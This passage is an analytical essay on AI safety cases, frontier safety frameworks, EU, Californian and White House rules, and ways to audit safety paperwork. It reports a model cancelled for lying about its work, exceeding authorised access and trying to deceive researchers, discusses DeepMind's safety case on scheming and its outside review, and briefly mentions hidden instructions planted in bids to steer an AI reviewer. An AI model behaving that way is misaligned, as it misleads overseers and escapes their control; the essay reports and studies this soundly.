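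In the first step, Δ stands for the difference between the two arrangements' inconsistency rates, −0.2 points, but in the second it stands for the new arrangement's own rate, 2.8%. The threshold does not test the claim under either meaning. The new arrangement could have been inconsistent 5% of the time, two-thirds more often than the old one, and still have passed. If the threshold applied to the difference instead, a rate of 8% would have passed.

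The difference is also tiny. If the percentages are shares of the 200 tenders, 3.0% is six tenders and 2.8% is between five and six. Assuming the two sets of results are independent, the uncertainty in the difference is about three percentage points either way, so the trial could not show whether the AI had made the process slightly better or noticeably worse.

A more basic problem is that consistency is only part of what the claim covers. Lee and colleagues define the risk across nine dimensions, including fairness, privacy and security. They measured fairness but report results only for inconsistency. Two reviewers who both favour large suppliers will agree closely. A supplier might also hide instructions to the AI in the text of a bid, and a test with synthetic tenders would probably miss this unless it included such a bid.

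The framework has a slot for an argument justifying the choice of comparison, which might have helped. Lee and colleagues left it out because government procurement rules already accept the human process. But an accepted process can still be unfair, just as a pump already on the market can be unsafe.

This is one illustrative example by the framework's designers, so it cannot show what templates usually do. It does show that a completed template can have an entry in every chosen slot and proceed in order to its conclusion while most of the claim remains unsupported. Lee and colleagues had no obvious reason to mislead readers, and they published enough detail for them to find the problems, which few companies in other industries have done.

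### The nearest thing to a real case

Google DeepMind has published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a released model, cannot cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The safety case does not appear to come from a template, but its reasoning resembles that of the cyber template. According to DeepMind, a harmful schemer would need to be as stealthy as the best humans and to understand its own situation. The model did badly on tests of both, so DeepMind concludes that it is not dangerous.

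For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) spent about four person-months examining the safety case. To counter its writers' confirmation bias, they tried to show that the model was not safe to deploy, and they wrote three countercases. They praised the clarity of the argument and DeepMind's decision to publish it, but found that it did not define "severe harm" or specify whether "internal deployment" meant a few researchers or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on the model's release.

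The reviewers thought the test results gave moderate support to the narrow claim that the model did badly on these tasks, and weak support to the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use. They found one of the general premises weaker. DeepMind assumed that people under ordinary supervision cannot cause severe harm, so an AI under similar supervision would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers found only a short paragraph supporting this, and offered as a counterexample the faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike sent out in July 2024, which crashed 8.5 million computers without any stealth. Their other example, a software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital over $460 million in 2012, is less convincing because the reviewers had themselves set the financial threshold for severe harm at $1 billion.

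This is evidence about safety cases in general, but it suggests where a template would need the most care. Each developer has to produce its own test results, but a premise about supervision would be the same for everybody, so a template would probably include it. If DeepMind's argument became a template, its least supported premise could appear in every company's safety case, and reviewers who had seen it repeatedly might not look for the missing evidence.

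The review also took three months. By the institute's February 2026 estimate, AI cyber capabilities would grow by more than half in that time. A shared template could save some of the effort if reviewers examined the common premises once and spent their time on what was specific to each model.

### Objections from safety engineers

Feakins and colleagues at York think AI researchers have borrowed the name of the safety case without enough of the method. Their main complaint is that AI safety cases start too late. In older industries, engineers start the safety case during design and maintain it until the system is retired. AI researchers mostly start with a finished model and argue that it passed its tests, as in the cyber template. In aviation, by comparison, engineers trust an aircraft because of decisions they made throughout its development, not just because it did not crash in testing.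 Feakins and colleagues fear that AI safety cases could become what Haddon-Cave called paper safety.

Hawkins points out that safety cases written late also invite bias, because the pressure to show that a system is safe increases once the system is complete. The Nimrod safety case was an extreme example.

A template could help with this if developers used it before training a model. They might then, for instance, leave unwanted knowledge out of the training data instead of testing the model for it afterwards. Feakins and colleagues offer their own GSN example, with separate branches for development, deployment and the period after release. But its top claim is that the system "does not lead to catastrophic impact", so it fixes the conclusion as firmly as the templates do.

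Feakins and colleagues also object to a proposal to turn AI safety-case arguments into fixed standards, because a safety case should suit its context and change with it. Wassyng and colleagues wanted almost the opposite for infusion pumps. The rapid changes of 2026 support Feakins and colleagues' objection, since a standard based on the inability argument would have been out of date within two years.

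### Are AI safety cases worth the effort?

Supporters give three main reasons for writing templates. Templates save time for teams with little experience. They make safety cases easier to compare, and Lee and colleagues imagine a shared registry that oversight bodies could use for this. They also expose gaps in research. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues admit that nobody can yet write a full and correct safety case for frontier AI, but they expect that drafting partial ones will help solve the open problems.

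The last reason has the best support. Writing the cyber template led Goemans and colleagues to five specific research questions, including how to measure how much a model helps real attackers. But they gained this insight by building the argument themselves, and a developer who fills in their template may never have to think about why it is structured as it is.

Joshua Clymer, who led one of the first papers on AI safety cases, also expects most of their value to come from clearer thinking. He says working on them made him take seriously faults that are too rare to show up in tests but common enough to appear in use. But he thinks publishing full safety cases is currently more work than it is worth, and would rather have companies report the risks they observe.

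Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, is more sceptical because he thinks writing a safety case would harm researchers' judgement by making them argue that a model is safe. Feakins and colleagues recognise this as an old debate in safety engineering and reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risks throughout development. QNX's experience supports both sides, because once its engineers had to record their doubts, they found problems they had missed earlier, and they did this within an assurance case.

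Greenblatt also doubts that companies could write convincing safety cases for the most dangerous systems within the next few years, or that they would voluntarily slow down if they could not. His colleague Buck Shlegeris thinks researchers spend too much time on plans that require companies to make large sacrifices. Better templates would not change these judgements, which are about politics and competition.

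Greenblatt also worries that some researchers are designing tests that would support a safety case if the model passed but would not change anyone's actions if it failed. The cyber template has this weakness. It includes a plan for withdrawing a model after release, but it doesn't commit the company to a course of action if the model scores above the threshold before release. Companies make such commitments, if at all, in their frontier safety frameworks.

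## Standard safety frameworks and reports for frontier AI companies

A frontier safety framework is an AI company's published rules for assessing severe risks and deciding what to do about them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks. Most also release a report, often called a system card, with each major model. The report describes the tests they ran and the safeguards they added.

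At first, companies could put whatever they liked in their safety frameworks and reports. Since 2025, the European Union, California and the White House have each specified some of what these documents should contain or who should check the work behind them. These rules mostly supply headings rather than a finished argument, so the evidence about them concerns safety documents in general, not templates specifically. A sample framework from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, is closer to a template, as are some sentences that OpenAI has reused from one report to the next.

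### The European Union's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted, explains how they can do so. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code's safety chapter as a minimum standard of practice. The Code is voluntary, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that a developer can show that it complies with the Act in other ways. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

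A developer's framework must describe how it will identify, analyse and reduce risks. It must define tiers of risk, the safeguards each tier needs and the criteria for calling a risk acceptable. Every developer must look for other dangers in addition to these four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation. According to BCLP, a law firm, the developer must repeat the assessment at least every 12 months.

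The developer then applies the framework to a particular model in a Safety and Security Model Report. The report is close to a safety case, because the developer must justify its conclusion that the risks are acceptable.

Two of the Code's requirements make it harder to present only favourable evidence. The developer must state the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold (in effect, its defeaters). For example, it might have to admit that its argument about biological weapons would fail if users found a reliable way around the model's refusals. The developer must also supply at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Because the samples are random, the company can't choose flattering ones, and a reader who finds a broken tool in two of the five has good reason to doubt the score.

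The Code is weaker where it lets a developer skip outside evaluation if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. The comparison has to meet several conditions, but it has the same weakness as the FDA's comparison of new infusion pumps with old ones.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, reads Model Reports. It normally receives the report by the time the model goes on sale, though a developer acting in good faith can send an interim version then and the full report up to 15 business days later. The office does not have to approve the report. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, get access to a model or order a recall. It can therefore reject a bad argument, but usually only after people have started using the model. Britain's offshore regulator had more power, because no platform could operate until the regulator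 had accepted its safety case.

### A framework with the text already written

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a framework following these rules might look like. METR wrote it in the voice of a hypothetical developer and drew mainly on the Code, with additions from California's law and a survey of existing company policies. It is in effect a template, although METR calls it an example.

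Its headings include monitoring after release, independent outside assessors, resource allocation and the "promotion of a healthy risk culture". A new developer could use them to find gaps in its plans. But a paragraph about risk culture would fit any company's framework equally well, much like the yearly review in Concentric's template for hospitals.

A framework is a promise about future conduct, so copying one is less misleading than copying a finding about a particular model. If a company copies METR's paragraph on outside assessors and then hires some, the copying does no harm. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of companies that used METR's text with companies that wrote their own.

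### California's SB 53

FPF's *California’s SB 53* describes the law as the first US state statute specifically on the safety and transparency of frontier AI. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025) dates its enactment to 29 September 2025. The law's main duties fall on large frontier developers, which train models with extremely large amounts of computing power and have annual revenues above $500 million.

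*SB 53* requires a frontier AI company to write, implement and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company uses recognised standards, sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and protects its models from theft. ZwillGen (2025), a law firm, adds that the company must update the framework every year and report assessments of catastrophic risk to the state. With each new frontier model, the company must also publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside assessors in them.

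The law sets the topics a company must cover but lets the company decide what to say about them. The documents are public and don't need official approval. An analysis by the California State Assembly called the approach "very light-touch" and said it relied on transparency to ensure safety.

The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, including when a company breaks its own framework. This makes a voluntary promise enforceable, but it also gives the company a reason to promise little, because a company cannot break a vague rule. For the smallest company covered by these duties, the maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

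SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A manager who knowingly hid test results, as BAE hid the Nimrod's open hazards, could expose the company to a penalty. Engineers whose confirmation bias led them to sincerely overlook unfavourable results, because they expected the model to be safe, probably would not.

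### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight:

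- Controls inside the company monitor what models can do and how they behave, both in training and in use.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The two-page accord contained no dates, but *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed on some in December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

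The accord mainly adds an outsider with a reason to ask for internal evidence. Avani Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but she is right that the accord does not define who may do the work, what makes an auditor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the example of a firm that helps design a company's controls, agrees to a narrow scope and then issues a favourable report. An auditor could also check only that the controls exist on paper, as auditors of military safety cases tended to do.

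The pledges are voluntary, and Trump said that AI firms should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms in almost the same words. Companies also made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in 2023, and researchers later scored 16 of these companies on how well their public conduct matched their promises. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was about 50%. The average for protecting models from theft was 17%. The scores were based on what companies had disclosed, so they may understate what some companies did.

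| Rules | What they prescribe | Main reader | Can the reader reject the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Contents of a framework; a justified conclusion about each model | The AI Office | Not normally before release; afterwards the Commission can order a recall |
| SB 53 | Topics for a public framework and for a report on each model | The public and state officials | No, but the attorney general can seek penalties |
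| White House Accord | Internal controls, an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | The board committee | The committee can demand repairs, but no law backs the accord |

### What OpenAI carried over

Standard wording can spread without anyone requiring it, as OpenAI's system cards show. In July 2025 the company released ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and use a computer for its user. It was the first product that OpenAI treated as "High" for biological and chemical capability under its frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but had "chosen to take a precautionary approach".

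Three weeks later, the system card for GPT-5 contained nearly the same passage with the model's name changed. In February 2026, OpenAI applied the same reasoning to cybersecurity when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High, again as a precaution and without definitive evidence.

Most of the material around these passages was new. The GPT-5 card included new test scores, a description of a new method for training the model to give safe answers, and an outside assessment by METR. Later cards were shorter. The GPT-5.2 card described the model's safeguards as "largely the same" as those in two earlier cards, so readers had to open the older documents to examine them.

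The reused passage committed OpenAI to extra safeguards on inconclusive evidence, so it did not help the company confirm that its models were safe. But the passage would be equally true of a model just short of the threshold and one well past it. Readers have to go to the test results to tell the difference, and those who have seen the passage three times may not check them. OpenAI did change its judgement when it rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical".

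Anthropic's risk reports are more like safety cases, because in each one Anthropic argues for a conclusion about a particular danger. In the first, published in October 2025, Anthropic considered whether Claude Opus 4 might sabotage its users' work and judged the risk very low but not completely negligible. METR reviewed the report and agreed with the conclusion, though it disagreed with parts of the reasoning. Four months later, Anthropic reached almost the same conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6, a much more capable model.

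The repeated verdict could mean that the risk had hardly changed or that the scale was too coarse to show a change. In April 2026, Anthropic judged that the risk from its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, was still very low but higher than for earlier models. That comparison gives readers more to question than the label "very low" does, because the increase needs an explanation.

### Did a framework ever stop a release?

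Anthropic did not put Mythos Preview on general sale, citing the model's hacking ability, and instead gave selected organisations access so that they could find and repair flaws in their software. According to the model's system card, this decision did not stem from the requirements of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy had thresholds for biological weapons and automated AI research but none for cyberattacks.

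The tests mattered a great deal, even though the framework had no rule for what they found. Anthropic's staff noticed a danger outside the framework's fixed list and acted on it, but the lack of a rule would also have let a less careful company release the model without violating its published framework.

OpenAI provided another example in September 2026, when it abandoned the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. Geo News' *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026) reports that internal tests had raised doubts about whether the model stayed within its authorised limits and reported its own actions accurately. Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026) adds that the model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers. Saachi Jain, a safety leader at the company, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards,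 according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026).

None of these accounts attributes the cancellation to the Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version set release thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that improve themselves. Lying about completed work does not clearly fit any of these categories. OpenAI may have applied a rule from a later version or an internal standard, or its managers may have decided that customers would not tolerate such a model. Whatever the reason, the company did not explain away the unfavourable result.

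The clearest effect of a framework on a release came in May 2025, when Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people with basic technical training to make biological weapons. Its policy required stronger safeguards unless the company could rule this out, so Anthropic released the model with them, although it had not shown that the model could give such help.

A developer could pass CSIRO's suggested test for updated models more easily by testing less. Anthropic's rule created the opposite incentive, because weak or missing evidence led to more protection. A company that wanted to avoid the expense of that protection had to investigate further, although it could still have chosen its tests badly.

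### What the grades measure

SaferAI, a French non-profit, graded the frameworks of 12 companies in late 2025. It used 65 criteria based on risk management in older industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Almost every company failed to put a number on the risk it would tolerate, to specify when it would pause development and to search systematically for unknown risks.

SaferAI also calculated that a company could score 52% by adopting the best practices already present in the other frameworks. SaferAI meant this as encouragement, but it also shows a limit of grading documents, because a company could copy the best paragraph on each subject and score well above every existing framework without changing how it built its models. The copied text would still have some value if an outsider, such as California's attorney general, could hold the company to it.

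The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, grades conduct as well as documents. A panel of experts considers 35 indicators, including test results, protection for whistleblowers and companies' answers to a survey. In December 2025 it gave these grades, on a scale where an A is worth about 4 points:

| Company | Grade | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.67 |
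| OpenAI | C+ | 2.31 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.08 |
| xAI | D | 1.17 |
| Z.ai | D | 1.12 |
| Meta | D | 1.10 |
| DeepSeek | D | 1.02 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.98 |

No company scored above a D for its plans to control AI systems more capable than people. These grades are harder to improve by copying, since a company cannot use another's test results. But the panel relied on public information and what companies chose to tell it, so a company with good practices that disclosed little would score badly, while one that described mediocre practices well might score well. The institute also has a position to defend, although its ranking broadly agrees with SaferAI's in placing Anthropic and OpenAI first.

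### David Robinson's criticism

David Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and wrote the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He also led the drafting of the company's current Preparedness Framework. In October 2026 he resigned, explaining in *The Atlantic* that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough".

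He objected to the way OpenAI worked more than to the reports. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) describes his criticism of "iterative deployment", in which the company releases a system and strengthens the safeguards when problems emerge. He thought this approach guaranteed regular failures, which would grow with the models' abilities. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes his view that the company "has thrived by trial and error".

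*OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese account of the essay from 华尔街见闻, reports Robinson writing that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft, nuclear reactors or the financial system safe. People with that experience would have known how a safety case becomes a formality. Robinson also described a training run in which the monitoring system raised an alarm but did not shut the model down, and somebody stopped the run by hand two and a half hours later.

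A company could truthfully list that monitoring system as a safeguard, and a standard report with a heading for monitoring would then look complete. A reader would learn about the delay only by asking what happened after an alarm. Robinson's account does not show that any OpenAI report left out such a fact, and he did not accuse the company of using its reports to confirm a conclusion it had already chosen.

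OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. These measures would help with a slow response to an alarm, but they do not address the departing staffer's complaint that staff who rush from one launch to the next have little time for careful planning. However, the company had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in the same week, at some cost to itself.

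Robinson concluded that pressure for safety had to come from outside the companies. His view deserves weight because he helped write the internal rules and would have had good reason to think them sufficient. But he is one person who left unhappy, and colleagues who stayed may see the same facts differently.

### How AI differs from older industries

Only a handful of companies build frontier models, which should make review easier. A regulator with a small expert staff could read every report in full, which the FDA could never do with thousands of devices a year. Having so few companies also means that a mistake in a shared format would affect most of the industry at once. A reviewer who rejected one company's argument might have only those of its few direct competitors to compare it with.

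The companies also release products quickly. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra at the beginning of September 2026 and two more GPT-6 models later that month, and had planned GPT-6.1 Astra for October. North Sea operators, by contrast, revise a safety case every five years. Even the EU's yearly review of a framework would come after several new models. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. This pace makes reusing text almost unavoidable, and staff are more likely to check the new scores than the old reasoning.

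Accident data are scarce. FDA's reviewers could compare a maker's argument with years of incident reports, whereas Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have disclosed only a small number of incidents in which models reached systems outside their tests. The lack of a disaster so far is weak evidence of safety. If a company had released 20 models without a catastrophe, and each carried the same independent risk, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that the risk was below about 14% per model, and nobody would accept a risk anywhere near that high. Companies therefore have to set their thresholds largely by expert judgement, and readers have few facts to check that judgement against.

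SB 53 now requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, which may slowly improve standard safety reports. Later versions could include questions based on real failures, as FDA's tables for pumps did.

In most older industries, the government imposed safety cases after an accident or a public inquiry. AI companies wrote their own frameworks first, and governments then built on them. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025) compared the third draft of the Code with what leading companies had already promised or were doing. Starting from existing practice makes rules realistic and helps regulators who know less about the technology than the companies do. The risk is that most companies will already comply with rules based on what they do. The minimum standards due in January 2027 carry this risk because the accord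 leaves each company to write its own.

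## How to detect a safety case that has become paperwork

The outside auditors that AI companies have promised to hire will have to tell a careful safety report from one that only looks careful. Both contain test results and signatures, and both usually conclude that the system is safe. Inspectors of aircraft, oil platforms and infusion pumps have long had the same problem.

Several practical tests can help. Comparing reused text and looking for hazards outside a template's list are the two that concern templates directly. The others, and nearly all the published research behind them, concern safety cases or safety audits in general.

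### What an approval is worth

An approval is evidence of safety only if the reviewer would probably have refused it to an unsafe system. In law, evidence is probative when it helps to prove or disprove a point. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, use "probative blindness" for safety work that reassures people without good reason. They find it in past accidents and in everyday safety work. An honest team can complete every required analysis without noticing that a dangerous design would also have passed.

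Passing a review is weak evidence that a system is safe if most unsafe systems pass too. Suppose that 90% of systems are safe and that two reviewers each pass 99% of the safe ones. If the more lenient reviewer also passes 95% of unsafe systems, a pass raises the chance that a system is safe from 90% to only 90.4%. If the stricter reviewer passes 30% of unsafe systems, a pass raises that chance to 96.7%.

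The difference is even greater when the reviewer refuses a system. Out of 1,000 systems, the lenient reviewer refuses nine safe ones and five unsafe ones, so most refusals are mistakes, and managers would have some excuse for ignoring them. The stricter reviewer refuses the same nine safe systems but 70 unsafe ones, so 89% of those refusals are correct.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, propose a revised method for assurance cases that applies this reasoning to each piece of evidence. Writers have to ask how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true, and how likely if it were false. One measure Bloomfield and Rushby recommend divides the difference between the two probabilities by their sum. Zero means the evidence is worthless, and a negative value means it counts against the claim. The lenient reviewer's pass scores 0.02 and the stricter reviewer's scores 0.53.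 Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against putting numbers on real evidence, and think judging each likelihood as low, medium or high is enough.

One example is the claim that a system "passed N tests". If failures along the way don't count, almost any system will eventually pass N tests. The claim should be that the system passed N tests in a row and that nobody observed any other failures. A template with the weak version would invite every writer to fill in a true but nearly useless number, while one with the strong version would correct the mistake for everyone.

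Measuring how often a reviewer passes unsafe systems is hard because nobody has a list of the unsafe ones. Planting flaws is one way to make such a list.

### Planted flaws

Someone outside the review team adds, say, ten errors to a draft safety case. One might be a test report for an older model, another a hazard marked as closed without support. The reviewers work as usual. Afterwards the organiser counts how many of the errors they found, tells them about the rest and removes every added error from the document.

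If the reviewers find four of the ten flaws, the 95% confidence interval for their true detection rate is about 12% to 74%. For a second team that found seven, it would be 35% to 93%. These intervals overlap too much to show which team was better. With 100 flaws and 40 found, the interval would shrink to between 30% and 50%, but an organiser would have to spread that many flaws over many reviews.

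Small trials are more informative when the result is terrible. A team that finds none of ten flaws probably detects fewer than 31% of them in general, which is reason enough to change how the team works. The walruses in the Gulf spill plans were an accidental trial of this kind, and the reviewers missed them.

The method can also be used to estimate roughly how many real errors remain. If the team that found four of the ten planted flaws also found six real ones, and both kinds were equally hard to find, the draft had about 15 real errors, of which nine remain. The uncertainty is again large, since a detection rate between 12% and 74% implies a total of eight to about 50. Planted flaws are probably easier to find than real ones, because somebody was able to think of them, so the estimate is more likely to be too low than too high.

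A senior engineer might need several days to invent convincing errors, and an error left in by mistake could do real harm. A company that wants a good score can also easily rig the trial by planting wrong part numbers that any proofreader would catch, or by warning the reviewers beforehand. Letting an outsider choose flaws based on past accidents would be better, such as a catastrophic hazard marked "Tolerable" without evidence. To test a template, the organiser should put half the flaws in standard paragraphs and half in new ones.

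### Decisions the safety case changed

SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) recommends using an assurance case to inform decisions throughout a system's life, from accepting the basic idea to deploying, changing and retiring the system. Hawkins also wants safety cases to influence the design, not just document it. A reviewer can therefore ask which decisions a safety case changed, then look for those decisions in the engineering records.

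Dates can show whether a safety case changed anything. If it led to a larger alarm on a pump, a draft from before the new alarm was ordered should mention the concern about the old one. The safety case at Sellafield would pass this test easily, because the operator abandoned two designs. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case could not tell whether it had affected the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

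A safety case that led to no changes may describe a good design, but a long run of them is harder to explain that way. If one safety case in five should reveal something worth changing, the chance of 20 in a row leading to no changes is about 1%.

The record should also show that someone carried out the decision. HSM's *Why safety audits fail* cites a New Jersey Transit train crash in September 2016 that killed one person and injured 114. In an earlier audit, the Federal Railroad Administration had called for emergency tools and working fire extinguishers on board, but neither was available during the crash. A record that ended with the recommendation would have made the audit look effective.

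This test takes an afternoon if the reviewer has access to the records. A company can cheat by crediting the safety case with changes its engineers were going to make anyway, or by saving up an easy improvement to announce. Talking to the engineer who made the change is a good way to detect either.

### Text carried over

Ordinary software can mark every sentence in a new safety case that also appears in an older one. A person then has to sort the matches. Definitions, methods and descriptions of identical hardware can stay the same, but test findings, risk ratings and statements about staff should be reused only if somebody has checked that they still hold.

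For this reason the overall percentage of shared text is a poor measure. A better one is the share of statements about the system itself that are carried over unchanged from the last report. If a report contains 60 statements about the system and 55 are carried over, the reviewer should ask who rechecked the 55 and when.

Text-comparison software costs almost nothing, but the reviewer needs both documents. HSE and the FDA could compare documents across whole industries, while outsiders can do so only where companies publish their reports, as many AI companies do. By comparing the reused text with recalls, the FDA could also learn which standard passages most often turn out to be wrong.

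Language models have made this test much easier to evade. A writer can use one to reword every paragraph in a minute, so that no sentence matches even though the facts are the same. Comparing the numbers, dates and test references would catch this, because rewording does not produce a new test. A match also does not prove neglect, since an engineer may have checked an old sentence carefully and found it still true.

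### Hazards outside the template's list

A reviewer can count the hazards that a team added to the template's list and ask where each one came from. If a team with an unfamiliar product added nothing, it probably stopped looking when it reached the end of the list. Adding nothing is less worrying if the product is a new version of a familiar pump.

Bloomfield and Rushby point out that an argument over a list of hazards is complete only if there is evidence that the list is complete. They suggest that a writer who has no such evidence add a claim that means "something missing here" and leave it unsupported, as a reminder. A template could include this claim by default. That would be more honest than the sample GSN template's assumption that somebody has correctly identified all the hazards.

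A second team can help estimate how many hazards a safety case is missing. Suppose one team uses the template and finds 20 hazards, and another works without it and finds 15, 12 of which the first team also found. The first team therefore found 80% of the second team's hazards. If it found the same share of all hazards, there are 25 in total. The two lists contain 23 different hazards, so about two remain undiscovered.

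That figure is probably too low, because engineers with the same training tend to overlook the same things. A second team is also expensive. A cheaper option is to give a nurse or a maintenance worker a day with the product and no list.

Teams can inflate the number of hazards they add by including trivial ones, so the reviewer should ask whether any of the added hazards led to a new control.

### Incidents compared with claims

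Once a system is in use, its safety case can turn out to be wrong. For each incident, a reviewer finds the relevant claim and records whether the writers missed the hazard, underestimated it, described it correctly, or relied on a control that failed. The reviewer then checks whether anyone revised the claim.

For example, a safety case might include the claim that a pump's alarm fails no more than once per 1,000 pump-years (years of use added up across all pumps). A group of hospitals then records five failures in 1,000 pump-years. If the claim were right, the chance of five or more failures would be only about 0.4%, so the claim is almost certainly wrong.

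Someone other than the safety case's author should make this comparison. SCSC warns of "conservatism bias", the tendency to favour old evidence over new. Its example is authors who have spent months or years on a case and then dismiss a growing number of failures in service. After the duct ruptured on Nimrod XV227, such a comparison could have led somebody to reopen the entry for hazard H73.

This test doesn't work on vague claims. No number of failures can contradict "the risk is low", so a company that expects the comparison has a reason to keep its claims vague. Companies can also record fewer incidents, or leave complaints uninvestigated, as Medtronic did. Catastrophes are too rare to count, so the reviewer has to use lesser events such as leaks, false alarms and near misses.

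### What the operators know

Very few people at RAF Kinloss knew that the Nimrod safety case existed. A reviewer could have found this out in a morning by asking them. The same problem may persist in newer British military projects. *When complicated governance meets complex reality* (2026) reports that what went wrong with the army's Ajax armoured vehicle included suppressed feedback and the sidelining of knowledge gained from experience.

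It matters less whether operators know the safety case itself than whether they know what it assumes. A nurse may follow every precaution in a pump's safety case without having heard of the document. The reviewer should ask a few people separately what they do when the pump's alarm sounds, whether they can always do it, and when they last could not. Hawkins makes this easier by separating the claims about how people operate a system from the argument about its design. This gives operators a short list of the claims that depend on them, which the reviewer can also use as a list of questions.

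Managers can prepare staff for questions about the safety case by briefing them or putting up a poster. Questions about the last time something went wrong, the kind that produced results at QNX, are harder to rehearse for. But staff will answer them candidly only if they trust that nobody will punish them.

### Defeaters and countercases

All these tests check a safety case from outside. Bloomfield and Rushby want its writers to attack it while they are still working on it. They say engineers should search for defeaters, which are ways the argument could fail, just as they search for hazards in a system, and should record what they find.

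A defeater is an objection to a safety case, and there are two kinds. Suppose a pump's maker claims that a confirmation screen stops tenfold dosing errors, and cites a trial with nurses. An undercutting defeater weakens the link between the evidence and the claim. For example, the nurses in the trial might have just been trained on the screen. A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim directly, for example a report that a nurse confirmed a tenfold dose. The maker has to show that the objection is mistaken, or change the pump or the safety case. Some doubts may remain, provided that people have examined and consciously accepted them, and that none would change the conclusion.

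A countercase takes this further by arguing that the system is unsafe. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving the job to a different team, which may think of objections that the original writers would not. One strong objection is enough for the countercase to succeed, because the safety case has to withstand them all. A completely independent team may spend its time on objections unrelated to the original argument. To avoid this, the team can start from the existing safety case and try to turn each of its claims into a doubt.

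SCSC reaches a similar position by comparing a safety case to a trial, where a court hears the prosecution as well as the defence. It accepts the argument against the system in the same document or a separate one, as long as the person responsible for the system considers it. SCSC also says that an assurance case can succeed without supporting its main claim, if it makes clear that the system is not yet safe. On this view, the hospital team that found 99 ways its pathway could fail had written a good safety case. However, SCSC is wary of Leveson's proposal to look only for danger, which it thinks could replace one bias with the opposite one.

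In 2020 Bloomfield and Rushby said that the usefulness of countercases still needed evaluation. The later evidence from QNX and from DeepMind's outside reviewers is encouraging, but it is thin because neither project had a comparison group.

### Can doubt become a box to tick?

A section headed "Defeaters considered" would be easy to add to a template, but writers could simply fill it with doubts they already know how to answer. As with hazards in a log, the fewer defeaters they listed, the easier it would be to claim that they had dealt with every one listed.

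Bloomfield and Rushby anticipate part of this problem. Their method requires a reason to believe that the list of doubts is complete, and in one example they admit they are not sure their list is complete and add an entry for "other doubts". But they also suggest lowering confidence in any claim that nobody has challenged. A writer could then raise the confidence in a claim by inventing a weak objection and answering it.

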